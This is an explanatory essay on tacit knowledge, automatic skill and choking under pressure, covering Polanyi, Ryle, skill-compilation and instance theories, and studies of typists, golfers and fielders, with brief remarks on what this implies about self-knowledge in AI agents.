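# Expert skill without self-monitoring, and what it implies about self-knowledge in AI agents

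## Skill that its owner cannot describe

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Swimming, recognising a face, reading an X-ray and playing an instrument all depend on it to some degree. Philosophers gave the idea its present form in the mid-twentieth century. Psychologists have since studied how some skilled people perform worse when they attend to what they are doing or try to describe it. Both lines of work bear on how much a capable agent has to know about itself, an old question about people that now also arises for AI systems.

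The usual example is the bicycle. Michael Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, observed that a person may ride perfectly well with no idea of how they keep their balance, or with an entirely wrong idea. Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, then supplied a rule. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, and the radius r of the curve must be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

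r ∝ v²/α

A bicycle moving at speed v around a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. When it leans at a small angle α, gravity's tendency to pull the rider over is proportional to gα, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two effects balance when v²/r = gα, so r = v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second and a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the radius is roughly 25 metres. At half that speed it is about 6 metres, so a slow rider has to steer much more sharply to correct the same tilt.

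Almost no cyclist could write this formula down, and Polanyi thought that studying it would not help anyone learn to ride. A cyclist's movements must fit the formula, but that cannot be enough to count as following it, since a falling stone's motion also fits a formula, though the stone has no knowledge. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, distinguishes two readings of tacit rule-following. The cyclist's case requires only the modest reading, on which a trained person acts in accordance with the rule without rehearsing it and is ready to correct mistakes. On the more ambitious reading, a hidden mental process applies the rule for the person, and Tanney objects that this leaves the person's success as mysterious as before.

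Polanyi may also have misdescribed what riders do. Stephen Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, draws on a 1988 study of bicycle control by Doyle, who noted that most riders believe they begin a turn by pointing the handlebars where they want to go. The tracks of wet tyres on a dry surface show that the front wheel first swings briefly the other way when a rider enters a quick turn. Gourlay concludes that cyclists do not follow Polanyi's rule at all, and that talk of tacit rules often just relabels a problem. This seems too strong as a verdict on the formula, because the tracks concern only the way into a turn, while the relation between lean, speed and radius holds in any steady turn. But the tracks do count against treating the formula as the procedure that riders use. They also make the example better, because they show that riders are mistaken about what their hands do, as well as unable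 to describe it.

Being able to state the right fact may not help a person perform a skill. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes an expert cyclist, Destin, whose friends built him a bicycle with a gear that reversed the steering. He knew exactly what they had changed, but he could not ride it until he had practised daily for eight months. By then he could no longer ride a normal bicycle, and he needed 15 minutes to recover that skill. This is one man's story, not an experiment, but Polanyi had noticed the same thing in people who put on spectacles that swap left and right. They know that they need only transpose what they see, yet they go about helplessly for days.

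### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this gap its standard name in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Knowing that means knowing a fact, such as that a bishop moves diagonally. Knowing how means being able to do something well, such as cook, argue or play chess. Ryle was arguing against what he called the intellectualist view, which holds that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some proposition that guides it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

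Ryle intends his regress argument to answer the objection that the stupid player lacks a further fact, about when to use which maxim. He also intends it to answer any later objection that posits another missing fact.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. They can pick the wrong rule, or misread the right one.
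3. By the supposition, then, considering the rule intelligently requires the agent first to consider another rule, about how to choose and use rules.
4. People can consider that other rule well or badly too, so it requires yet another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of preliminaries, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently. The supposition is false.

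Ryle compared the situation to a world in which no one has any money, so no one can get a loan either. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of an instruction manual. To use one, a person must already know what a screwdriver is and how to handle it. If that also took instructions, the person would need a manual for the manual. Ryle found the same structure in reasoning. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts and recites this premise but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. He lacks the ability to draw the inference, and no extra premise can supply it.

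The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gathers the main objections to Ryle's regress argument. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door acts on the knowledge that doors open this way, without formulating the thought. Facts can therefore guide action without being considered first, so intellectualists don't need the supposition in step 1. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson added that the regress starts only if people consider propositions intentionally, and often they don't. On their version of intellectualism, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. Ryle's more recent defenders answer that applying the right knowledge can be clever or stupid even when it isn't deliberate, and that this is enough to restart the regress.

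The dispute remains open, but Ginet stops the regress by granting the part of Ryle's view that matters for skill, which is that knowledge can guide an action without any accompanying commentary. The regress does not show that skilled people cannot describe what they do, let alone that describing it would harm them. Ryle himself thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. On his account, cookery books and Aristotle's logic came about when someone extracted the principles from a practice that already worked. He thought such principles were useful mainly to learners.

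### What the skilled person attends to

Ryle's argument leaves open what a skilled person is aware of during the act. Polanyi answered by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is awareness of the thing a person is attending to, and subsidiary awareness is awareness of the things they rely on in order to attend to it. Someone using a stick for the first time to feel their way in the dark notices jerks against the palm. With practice, the jerks fade and the person feels the tip of the stick touching objects. The person still relies on the sensations in the hand, but now attends from them to the object at the far end.

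Skilled performance can break down when the performer attends to its parts. Polanyi's example is a pianist who paralyses himself by concentrating on his fingers. The finger movements had their meaning in the music, and they lose it when he attends to them for their own sake. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had made the stronger claim that it is logically impossible to rely on a thing for the sake of something else and attend exclusively to that thing at the same moment. On this view, a performer who succeeded in focusing completely on the elements of a skill would stop performing altogether.

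Much of Polanyi's claim depends on the word "exclusively". It is logically possible for a pianist to keep most of her attention on the phrase and a little on her left hand, and whether that harms her playing is a question for experiment. Polanyi relied on illustrations that readers could try, such as saying the word "table" twenty times until it turns into noise, and had no measurements of pianists. He also qualified his claim, writing that the loss of meaning is hardly ever complete and that studying the separate movements of a skill may be useful in training.

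Subsidiary awareness is not the same as unconsciousness. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites experiments by Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. An experiment by Lazarus and McCleary falls between these two cases. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years but had accepted it by 1960. So a person who cannot say how she does something may feel a great deal of what she is doing and lack the words for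 it, or may feel none of it.

### The basic terms

Knowledge can be tacit for different reasons. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds, according to the Chicago Reference page for his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*: things that someone could describe if they took the trouble, things the body does that its owner cannot describe, and things that belong to a society, such as the rules of a language. His example of the bodily kind is balancing on a bicycle.

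Psychologists make a related distinction between procedural knowledge, which a person uses in doing a task, and declarative knowledge, which a person can state. The classic evidence is a patient known as H.M., who could form no new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby tissue to relieve his epilepsy. Over ten trials, he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This seems to be procedural learning without declarative learning. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers re-examined the case and found that H.M. could not begin the task until someone told him again what it was, so he still needed declarative knowledge to use what he had learned. Most real skills probably combine both kinds of knowledge.

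A practised skill is automatic when it runs fast and with little attention to its steps. Automaticity differs from tacitness, which concerns what the skill's owner can say about it. An adult may tie a shoelace automatically and still be able to talk a child through it, while a learner on a bicycle gives the task full attention and cannot say how the balancing works. Explicit monitoring is deliberate attention to the steps of a skill while performing it. Polanyi's pianist has an automatic skill and disrupts it by explicit monitoring.

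### Five senses of knowing one's own workings

Knowing one's own workings can mean at least five things, and evidence about one of them may have little bearing on another. A golfer who cannot say how she hits a good shot may therefore still know herself in other ways.

1. *Stating the steps of her performance.* She can say what her body does during a putt: when the shoulders start to move, what the wrists do, how far back the club goes. She may hole putt after putt and get all this wrong, as Doyle's cyclists were wrong about their handlebars.
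2. *Having a self-model that guides her action but that she cannot report.* A self-model is any representation that a system has of itself. Her nervous system may predict how the stroke is going to feel and correct the movement when the feeling does not match, though she has no access to the prediction. Scientists who study movement call a mechanism that makes such predictions a forward model.
3. *Detecting her own errors.* She knows as the club meets the ball that she has pushed it to the right, well before it slides past the hole.
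4. *Knowing what she can and cannot do.* With a pond in front of her that takes a shot of 200 metres to clear, she knows that she hits the ball 180, and she plays short.
5. *Knowing her situation.* She knows that this is the last hole, that she leads by one stroke, and what winning would bring her. What the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning world models good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would bring about, belongs under this heading.

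In ordinary life, being able to describe a skill is separate from being able to judge how well one performs it. A golfer who cannot describe her swing may still judge her range to within a few metres and know the leaderboard by heart, while her retired coach may describe the swing faultlessly but badly overrate his own chances of hitting a ball over the pond.

Polanyi and Ryle, whose examples underlie most discussions of inarticulate skill, claimed only that skilled people may not know the steps they follow. Polanyi held that people know they have got the muscular acts right when the performance succeeds. Ryle went further and made error detection part of what separates a skill from a habit. He thought drill produces automatisms, as when a seal learns circus tricks or a recruit learns to slope arms. But teaching a recruit to shoot or read a map makes him "a judge of his own performance",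 who learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them. Someone with a skill in Ryle's sense may be unable to state any rules but will still notice when things go wrong.

If people perform best without monitoring themselves, a capable AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own, might also lack knowledge of itself. The premise is disputed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts at their best act without deliberate thought, but his critics think he misdescribed them. The conclusion also depends heavily on what self-knowledge means. An agent that could not say how it arrives at its actions would resemble a cyclist who cannot explain how they balance. An agent that did not know what it could do, or what situation it was in, would be much stranger, and neither cycling nor piano playing offers an example of it.

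## Theories of how practice removes the need for attention

A beginner at the piano has to think about which finger comes next, but after a few years of practice she doesn't. Psychologists agree that this happens but disagree about what has changed. She may have merged the old steps into one, or stopped using them because she now remembers the result. The answer affects what she could say about how she plays, and whether paying attention to her fingers should make her play worse.

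### Three stages

Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's 1967 book gives the best-known description of the change, dividing skill learning into three stages. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, summarises a version that Fitts published in 1964. In the cognitive stage, the learner learns enough to perform the task crudely, and often talks herself through it. In the associative stage, she corrects errors in her initial understanding and gradually stops talking herself through the task. In the autonomous stage, her performance keeps improving slowly, often indefinitely.

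This description fits a wide range of skills but gives no mechanism. It places the end of self-talk in the middle stage without explaining why the learner no longer needs it.

### Practice has to be consistent

Repeating a task does not always make it automatic. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes experiments in which people looked for characters in a rapid series of displays. Before each trial, a person saw a memory set of one to four characters. The person then saw 20 frames in immediate succession, each with up to four characters, and had to report any member of the memory set that appeared. Half the trials contained one target, and the rest contained none.

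The experimenters chose the characters in two ways. Under consistent mapping, a target on one trial was never a distractor (a character to ignore) on another. Someone might look for 7, 4, 8 and 1 on one trial and 2, 5, 8 and 3 on the next, both times among consonants. Under varied mapping, a target on one trial could be a distractor on another. Someone who looked for M, J, D and G on one trial had to look for C, J, K and H on the next, with M, D and G now among the distractors.

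Under varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember or search through, as would happen if they compared characters one at a time. Under consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest one under varied mapping. Shiffrin and Schneider called the slow process under varied mapping controlled search and the fast process under consistent mapping automatic detection.

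People already know digits from letters, so the difference might have come from a lifetime of reading rather than from the mapping. A follow-up with four new participants therefore used only consonants, with B to L as one set and Q to Z as the other. Over the first 1,500 trials, with frames of 200 milliseconds, the participants went from finding just over 50% of the targets to finding about 90%, and their false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. They said they had rehearsed the memory set hard for about 600 trials and then gradually stopped. After 600 more trials with frames of 120 milliseconds, they were finding about 82%. The experimenters estimated that controlled search would have needed frames of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

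Then the experimenters swapped the two sets, so that the old targets became distractors. The participants knew about the swap, but their performance fell below where it had started when they were novices. They had taken about 900 trials to reach 90% the first time, and took about 2,100 to reach it again. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that a practised target draws attention whether or not the person wants it to, so the old targets kept pulling attention away from the new ones. Four people is a small sample, but the fall was large, and it shows that automatic performance can be hard to switch off on request.

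### Compiling facts into procedures

Anderson explained the stages with a mechanism that he built into ACT, a computer model of thinking. ACT stores facts separately from skills. A skill consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if this is the goal and these things are true, do that". A beginner has only facts about the task and general-purpose productions for following instructions. At each step she must fetch the relevant fact into working memory, the small store that holds whatever she is currently using. This slows her down and makes her lose track of intermediate results.

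Practice then turns the facts into productions by two processes. Composition joins productions that follow one another into a single production. Proceduralization writes the facts into the production, so that the person no longer has to fetch them. Anderson's example is dialling Mary's number, 432-2815:

1. The learner starts with two general rules. To dial a number, dial its first digit. After dialling a digit, dial the one that follows it. She has to hold Mary's number in mind to use either rule.
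2. Composition joins them: to dial a number, dial its first digit and then its second.
3. Proceduralization fills in the digits: to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3.
4. Repetition extends this until one rule does everything: to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815.

If each run of a task joins neighbouring productions in pairs, a task that began with eight productions would need four, then two, then one. The process stops when the conditions of a joined production no longer all fit in working memory.

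Anderson saw the same changes in a geometry student learning to tell when two triangles are congruent. On the first problem, the student read out the rule about two sides and the angle between them, matched it to the diagram piece by piece, and kept losing his place. After four more problems, he named the right rule "right off the top of my head" without reciting it. Because this is only one student, the example illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

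A compiled skill leaves room in working memory for a second task, but it is narrow, so a rule compiled for dialling Mary's number can dial only that number. People may also be unable to put a compiled skill into words. Some, for example, can recall a familiar telephone number only by dialling it. Compilation does not erase the memory of the number itself, and Anderson suspected that these people had forgotten it because they had stopped using it. If he is right, some apparently tacit knowledge is the result of ordinary forgetting, and a pianist who also teaches should be able to describe more of their technique than one who only performs.

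In Anderson's theory, the learner goes through facts first because a production controls behaviour directly, so a bad one can do a lot of damage. Suppose someone tells a gullible child that whatever she wants has already happened. If she stores this as a fact, she will soon find that it is false and ignore it, but if it went straight in as a production, she would stop trying to get anything.

### Remembering the answer

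In Anderson's theory, the expert still does what the beginner did, but in compressed form. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes that the expert stops working out the answer and remembers it instead. Children learning addition, for example, begin by counting and end up remembering that 3 + 4 is 7.

Logan reproduced the change in adults with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet: B, C. They take about a second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter they count, which comes to roughly two seconds for A + 2. According to the theory, each attempt also does the following:

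1. Attending to the problem is enough to store a record of the attempt, whether or not the person means to learn anything. The record, called an instance, contains the goal, the problem, how the person interpreted it and the response.
2. Each attempt leaves its own instance. Ten attempts at A + 2 leave ten instances, not one stronger memory.
3. Attending to the problem again is also enough to start retrieving the instances stored for it, all at the same time.
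4. The retrievals race one another, and the fastest of them races the counting. The person can answer as soon as anything finishes.

Practice speeds a person up only by giving her more instances in memory, which makes it more likely that one of them will come back quickly. Neither the counting nor any single retrieval gets faster. Similarly, a shopper who asks twenty assistants where the milk is and goes with the first reply will wait less than one who asks a single assistant, even though no assistant answers any faster.

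The arithmetic is easy if retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, in which a retrieval is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has already taken. Suppose that single retrievals take 2 seconds on average. The probability that one is still unfinished after t seconds is e^(−t/2). The fastest of n independent retrievals is unfinished only if all n of them are, and the probability of that is

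(e^(−t/2))^n = e^(−nt/2)

This is another exponential distribution, with an average of 2/n seconds. On average, one instance of A + 2 = C therefore takes 2 seconds, the fastest of 4 takes 0.5 seconds, and the fastest of 20 takes 0.1 seconds. If counting times had the same distribution as a single instance, counting would finish first one time in 5 against 4 instances and one time in 21 against 20.

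The first few instances save the most time. Going from 1 to 4 saves 1.5 seconds, while the next 16 save only 0.4 between them. Practice on almost any task shows this pattern, from rolling cigars to proving theorems, and psychologists summarise it in the power law of practice:

T = a + bN^(−c)

T is the time the task takes after N practice trials. The constant a is the time that practice cannot remove, such as the time needed to see the problem and press a key. The constant b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how quickly practice removes it. In the example, a is 0, b is 2 and c is 1.

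Real learning is slower than that. Logan gave people 80 alphabet problems 72 times each over 12 sessions, and their times fitted values of c between about 0.24 and 0.33. He explained this by replacing the exponential with a Weibull distribution, which allows c to be less than 1 and can make very short retrieval times rarer. If c is 0.3 in the example, the fastest of 4 instances takes about 1.3 seconds on average, and the fastest of 20 takes about 0.8.

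The theory also predicts that people's times should become less variable with practice, and that the same value of c should describe both this change and the speed-up. A single value fit the data nearly as well as two separate values, both in alphabet arithmetic and in experiments where people judged whether strings of letters were words. In the word experiments, people sped up mostly on the strings they had practised, as they would if they were remembering particular cases.

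The fit failed for problems that added 5. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly began to learn these faster, and several said they had set out to memorise them because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. The race model does not include a decision to memorise something. Rickard later found, in similar tasks, that people had switched entirely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The power law held separately for trials on which they calculated and trials on which they remembered, but not for all trials combined. Delaney, Reder, Staszewski and colleagues (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, also concluded that the law applies to each strategy separately.

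The evidence that people remember particular problems has held up better than the mathematics of the race. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) accept that people store and use specific examples, even though Anderson himself proposed the compilation theory. They cite an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people who practised a few problems such as D + 3 = G could also answer them quickly in reverse. A compiled procedure for counting forwards should help little with counting backwards, but someone who remembers the whole equation can use it in either direction.

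Once retrieval is always faster than counting, a person gets from A + 2 to C without passing through B. Logan thought this might be why automatic performance seems unconscious. Counting has steps that a person can notice one by one, whereas retrieval is a single step that ends too soon to inspect. She can still count if she wants to. But if someone asks how she knew the answer and she says she counted, she is describing what she did on the first trial, not the hundredth. People also keep some control over automatic performance. Skilled typists and speakers, for example, can often stop within a keystroke or a syllable of making an error.

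It is less clear how far this applies to sport. In Logan's version, a stored instance helps only with an identical problem, and no golfer faces exactly the same putt twice. He thought a different theory, in which people gradually settle on the fastest of several methods, might suit motor skills better. But later researchers extended the idea of stored instances to typing, and the theory in *motor control for instance* extends it to basic actions such as moving a hand or placing the feet.

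### Why attention might disrupt a practised movement

These theories do not imply that attention does harm. A practised person who goes back to counting from A to C still gets the right answer, only a second or two later. Attention could hurt a batter facing a fast ball if it made him go back to a slower method, because he would not have time to hit the ball. Psychologists who study choking have proposed more specific ways in which attention could hurt.

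*Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, by Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, begins with a theory that Roy Baumeister published in 1984. He proposed that when a lot depends on a performance, people become self-conscious and try to make sure they are moving correctly. Because they don't consciously know how to coordinate their muscles, he argued, the extra care makes them perform worse.

Richard Masters's theory of reinvestment (1992) gives more weight to what the performer learned in lessons. A golfer under pressure starts to think about how she is putting, and controls the stroke with rules she remembers from learning the game, such as keeping her wrists firm. Her stroke then returns to something like its early form, with each part under deliberate control. On this theory, someone with no such rules has nothing to reinvest, so Masters proposed that people would choke less if they learned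 a skill while distracted from forming rules about it.

In Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr's explicit monitoring theory (2001), practice combines the parts of the golfer's stroke into a unit that runs without supervision, and attending to the parts splits it up again. The golfer must then start each part separately, which takes time and creates a chance of error wherever one part follows another. This explanation does not depend on remembered rules. For example, dialling Anderson's telephone number, 432-2815, digit by digit creates six transitions that are absent when it is dialled as one unit. If each transition went wrong once in a hundred times, about 6% of calls would fail.

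These two theories have opposite implications for coaching. If a coach films her students and makes them study their strokes, Beilock and Carr, like Baumeister, would expect the students to get used to being self-conscious and choke less. Masters would expect them to pick up rules that they will later misuse. The theories are less clear about whether the harm comes from watching a movement or only from trying to control it. Some reviewers read Beilock and Carr as attributing the harm to watching and Masters as attributing it to control, but Christensen and colleagues found no clear distinction between the two in Beilock and Carr's account.

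Gabriele Wulf's constrained action hypothesis focuses on the many fast, automatic corrections the body makes during a movement, and less on what the performer once learned. A person who tries to consciously control her limbs interferes with these corrections. Her movement becomes stiffer and less able to adjust, though she doesn't necessarily go back to a beginner's steps. Wulf argues that attending to the effect of the movement instead, such as the path of the ball, doesn't interfere with the corrections. Beginners also rely on automatic corrections, for instance to keep their balance, so on her view they too should do better when they attend to the effect.

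All of these theories attribute choking to too much attention to the movement, whereas the distraction account attributes it to too little attention to the task. *Choking under pressure* (Yu, 2015) describes how worries about the outcome take up working memory that the task needs. This should hurt mental arithmetic more than a practised putt. Beilock and Rob Gray have therefore suggested that both accounts are right, for different skills. They think the explanation depends on how much a skill relies on working memory, not on whether it is physical or intellectual. A golfer could then choose the wrong club because she was worrying, and miss an easy putt because she was watching her wrists.

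Processing efficiency theory, a newer version of the distraction account, adds that worry also prompts extra effort, and performance suffers only when that effort isn't enough. In attentional control theory, another newer version, a threat draws attention to itself and makes irrelevant things harder to ignore, so it can impair performance even when working memory isn't full. Christensen and colleagues point out that listening for tones while putting is therefore a poor imitation of fearing humiliation. An expert who copes easily with the tones might still perform badly when afraid.

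Yu adds a theory popular with behavioural economists, that high stakes make people too excited to perform well. This theory is harder to apply to experts because, under the usual law about arousal, arousal tends to help with simple or well-learned tasks.

Christensen and colleagues also argue that Baumeister, Masters, and Beilock and Carr all infer too much from the fact that attention to a movement can sometimes disrupt it. That fact does not show that expert movement is always automatic, or that experts do best with no conscious control. Christensen and colleagues hold that experts combine automatic movement with conscious adjustment, a view they and others call meshed control.

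The table lists what each theory predicts in the experiments psychologists use to test these theories. Some entries are inferences, because Shiffrin and Schneider, Anderson, and Logan were explaining learning, not choking under pressure.

| Theory | Unrelated second task | Skill-focused attention | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection (Shiffrin and Schneider) | Novices get worse. Experts cope if their practice was consistent. | No clear prediction. | No clear prediction. |
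| Compilation (Anderson) | Novices get worse, because both tasks need working memory. Experts cope. | Novices change little. Experts slow down if they go back to using stated facts. | No direct prediction. |
| Instances (Logan) | Novices get worse if the task interferes with their method. Experts can use memory or the method, but may suffer if the task interferes with retrieval. | Novices change little. Experts slow down if they go back to the method. | No direct prediction. |
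| Reinvestment (Masters) | Novices get worse but form fewer rules. Experts cope. | Novices change little. Experts get worse, especially if they know many rules. | Experts get worse, especially if they know many rules. Novices have little automatic control to lose. |
| Explicit monitoring (Beilock and Carr) | Novices get worse. Experts cope. | Novices change little. Experts get worse. | Novices tolerate being made self-conscious. Experts get worse. |
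| Constrained action (Wulf) | Experts cope, and may gain if the task takes their mind off their body. No clear prediction for novices. | Novices and experts both do worse than when they attend to the effect of the movement. | Both get worse if pressure turns their attention to their body. |
| Distraction | Novices get worse. Experts get worse only where the skill still needs working memory. | Little harm, unless the instruction itself takes up working memory. | Novices get worse. Experts get worse where the skill needs working memory or, in attentional control theory, where effort cannot overcome the pull of the threat. |

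## Experiments on what skilled performers know about their own actions

If practice removes the need to attend to the steps of a skill, experts should often have little to say about those steps. Researchers have tested this without disturbing the skill by letting people perform normally and asking them about the steps before or afterwards.

### Typists and the blank keyboard

Typing is convenient to study because anyone can check what typists say about the keys against a keyboard. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) reports four experiments on typing. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes the largest, in which 100 students and local residents took a short typing test. They averaged 72 words a minute, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy. They then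 had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard, and placed an average of 15 of the 26 correctly.

Someone who filled in the letters at random would get one right on average, so the typists knew a good deal about the keyboard. But they knew much less on paper than they showed when typing. Part of the gap came from how the experimenters asked. When the questions were about specific keys, accuracy rose from about 57% to 79%, still well below the typists' 94% accuracy when typing.

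These typists may once have known where every key was and then forgotten, as Anderson suspected had happened to people who can recall a telephone number only by dialling it. To test this, the researchers taught 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once reasonably proficient, the typists filled in a blank Dvorak keyboard and got 17 letters right, about as many as other typists had on the ordinary keyboard. Gordon Logan, who supervised the work, concluded that people cannot say where the keys are because they never consciously learn their locations. That would be hard to reconcile with theories in which a learner starts with facts and turns them into procedures.

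Logan's conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The typists took the test after they had become proficient, so they may have known more letters in their first few hours and forgotten some since. They also had years of ordinary typing experience, unlike complete beginners. Logan himself remembered typing classes that began by making pupils memorise the keyboard. The researchers suggested that people now learn to type by trial and error when they are very young. If so, one reason today's typists don't know the keys may be that nobody taught them.

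### Golfers' accounts of a putt

A golfer may know a lot about putting in general but remember little of the putt she has just hit. Beilock and Carr measured both kinds of knowledge in 2001, in the first two experiments of a series that later tested choking. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints them.

The first experiment compared 16 members of a university golf team with 32 students who were new to golf, 16 of them athletes and 16 without sports training. Everyone hit 70 putts from the same spot, stopping twice to write down the steps of a typical putt. After the last putt, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them to write down the steps of that particular putt. The golf team listed the most steps for a typical putt and the fewest for the last one. The students without sports training did the reverse.

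Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia. They proposed that experts remember little of a stroke because they make it without paying attention to it. To check whether the golfers had simply left out steps they no longer needed, such as reading the green before a seventieth identical putt, Beilock and Carr removed those steps from the golfers' general accounts, counted again and found the same pattern.

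In the second experiment, the researchers also had people putt from nine spots. The participants were 36 novices and 36 students who had played at least two years of high-school varsity golf, and half of each group used a putter with an S-shaped, oddly weighted shaft. If experts remember little about their putts because they attend little to them, a strange putter should make them attend more and so remember more. Everyone then took ten more putts. Just before the last putt, the researchers warned them to watch what they did because they would have to describe it.

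| Group | Steps listed for a typical putt | Steps recalled from a putt, no warning | Steps recalled from a putt, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Golf team | 8.4 | 5.6 | not tested |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.3 | 6.8 | not tested |
| Other students new to golf | 5.6 | 7.7 | not tested |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Experienced, normal putter | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
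| Experienced, bent putter | 10.3 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Novice, normal putter | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Novice, bent putter | 6.7 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

Experienced golfers using the bent putter putted less accurately than experienced golfers using a normal one, though still better than novices, and they recalled more steps than any other group. The bent putter made no clear difference to novices, as one would expect if they were already attending to each step.

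"Amnesia" may be too strong a word for how little the experienced golfers with normal putters remembered of their last putt. They recalled about 1.7 fewer steps from it than they listed for a typical putt, and about 1.5 of the missing steps concerned sizing up the putt. They recalled 4.9 steps about the movement itself, compared with 5.3 for a typical putt, a difference that could easily have been chance. The comparison with novices is stronger evidence of amnesia, since novices with the same putter recalled 7.3 steps about the movement.

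The warning helped them too, which suggests that part of the gap arose because they weren't watching what they did, though they could have. The counts also include every step reported, whether or not it was correct, so a golfer could list five things her wrists did and be wrong about all of them.

Among the students new to golf in the first experiment, those who described a typical putt in more detail also putted more accurately at the start (r = −0.52 between the number of steps described and the size of the error). This correlation had disappeared by the last few putts, and the golf team never showed it. The evidence is weak because there were only 16 students, but it fits the idea that facts help mainly at the beginning.

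### What people believe about catching a ball

A typist who misplaces a letter has got one fact wrong. People who catch balls can be wrong about the whole method.

When someone throws a ball straight toward a fielder, the angle at which she looks up at it changes during the flight. If the ball is going to drop in front of her, the angle rises and then falls. If it is going over her head, the angle rises faster and faster. If it is going to reach her at eye level, the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Studies have found that fielders speed up or slow down to keep the angle changing in this last way, so they don't have to work out in advance where the ball will land.

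The pattern follows from simple mechanics if one ignores the air. Let the ball start at eye level with horizontal speed u and return to eye level at the fielder T seconds later. After t seconds its height above her eye is gt(T − t)/2, with g for gravity as before, and its horizontal distance from her is u(T − t). The angle of gaze α therefore satisfies

tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u)

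The time remaining cancels out, so tan α grows steadily until the ball arrives, even though it starts to fall halfway through. At a horizontal speed of 6 metres per second, the angle is about 22 degrees after half a second and 39 degrees after one second. Air resistance changes the formula, but the angle still rises throughout.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, and he was still wrong about how fielders use it. Some of the others credited experience but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they judged by where the ball reached its highest point. They can't be doing this,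 because fielders start running the right way before the ball gets there, and nothing in their view marks the moment it does.

In the next experiment the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them how it would change for balls that ended in five different places. Average scores were as high as 98% for some of these places, but only 28% for a ball caught in front of the eyes. Most students said that the angle for that ball would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this as about the answers they got right, and the skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

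The third experiment tested whether people can report what their eyes do during a catch if they are asked immediately afterwards, rather than away from the task. Nine students caught balls while thinking about their angle of gaze, and after each throw they picked the best of seven descriptions of it. The researchers filmed them to measure the actual angle. In the catch each student made closest to eye level, the angle rose throughout. One student picked that description, six said that the angle rose and then stayed constant, and two said that it dropped sharply at the end.

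The two who reported a drop were plainly wrong about something that had just happened to them. The six were nearly right, because the angle does rise more slowly towards the end, and they may have mistaken a slow rise for none. Reed and colleagues reply that people in earlier experiments controlled the angle at values well above any in this one, so they must be able to register such changes. But the claim is that people can control a change without noticing it, so this reply doesn't tell us whether the six had a fair chance of noticing.

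Fielders might also be using some other cue that they could have described if asked. The researchers answer that any cue that works must be closely tied to the angle of gaze, so someone who consciously knew the cue should have been able to work out how the angle changes once the experimenters brought it up. This argument is persuasive for the students who confidently reported a drop, though people often fail to draw simple inferences from what they know.

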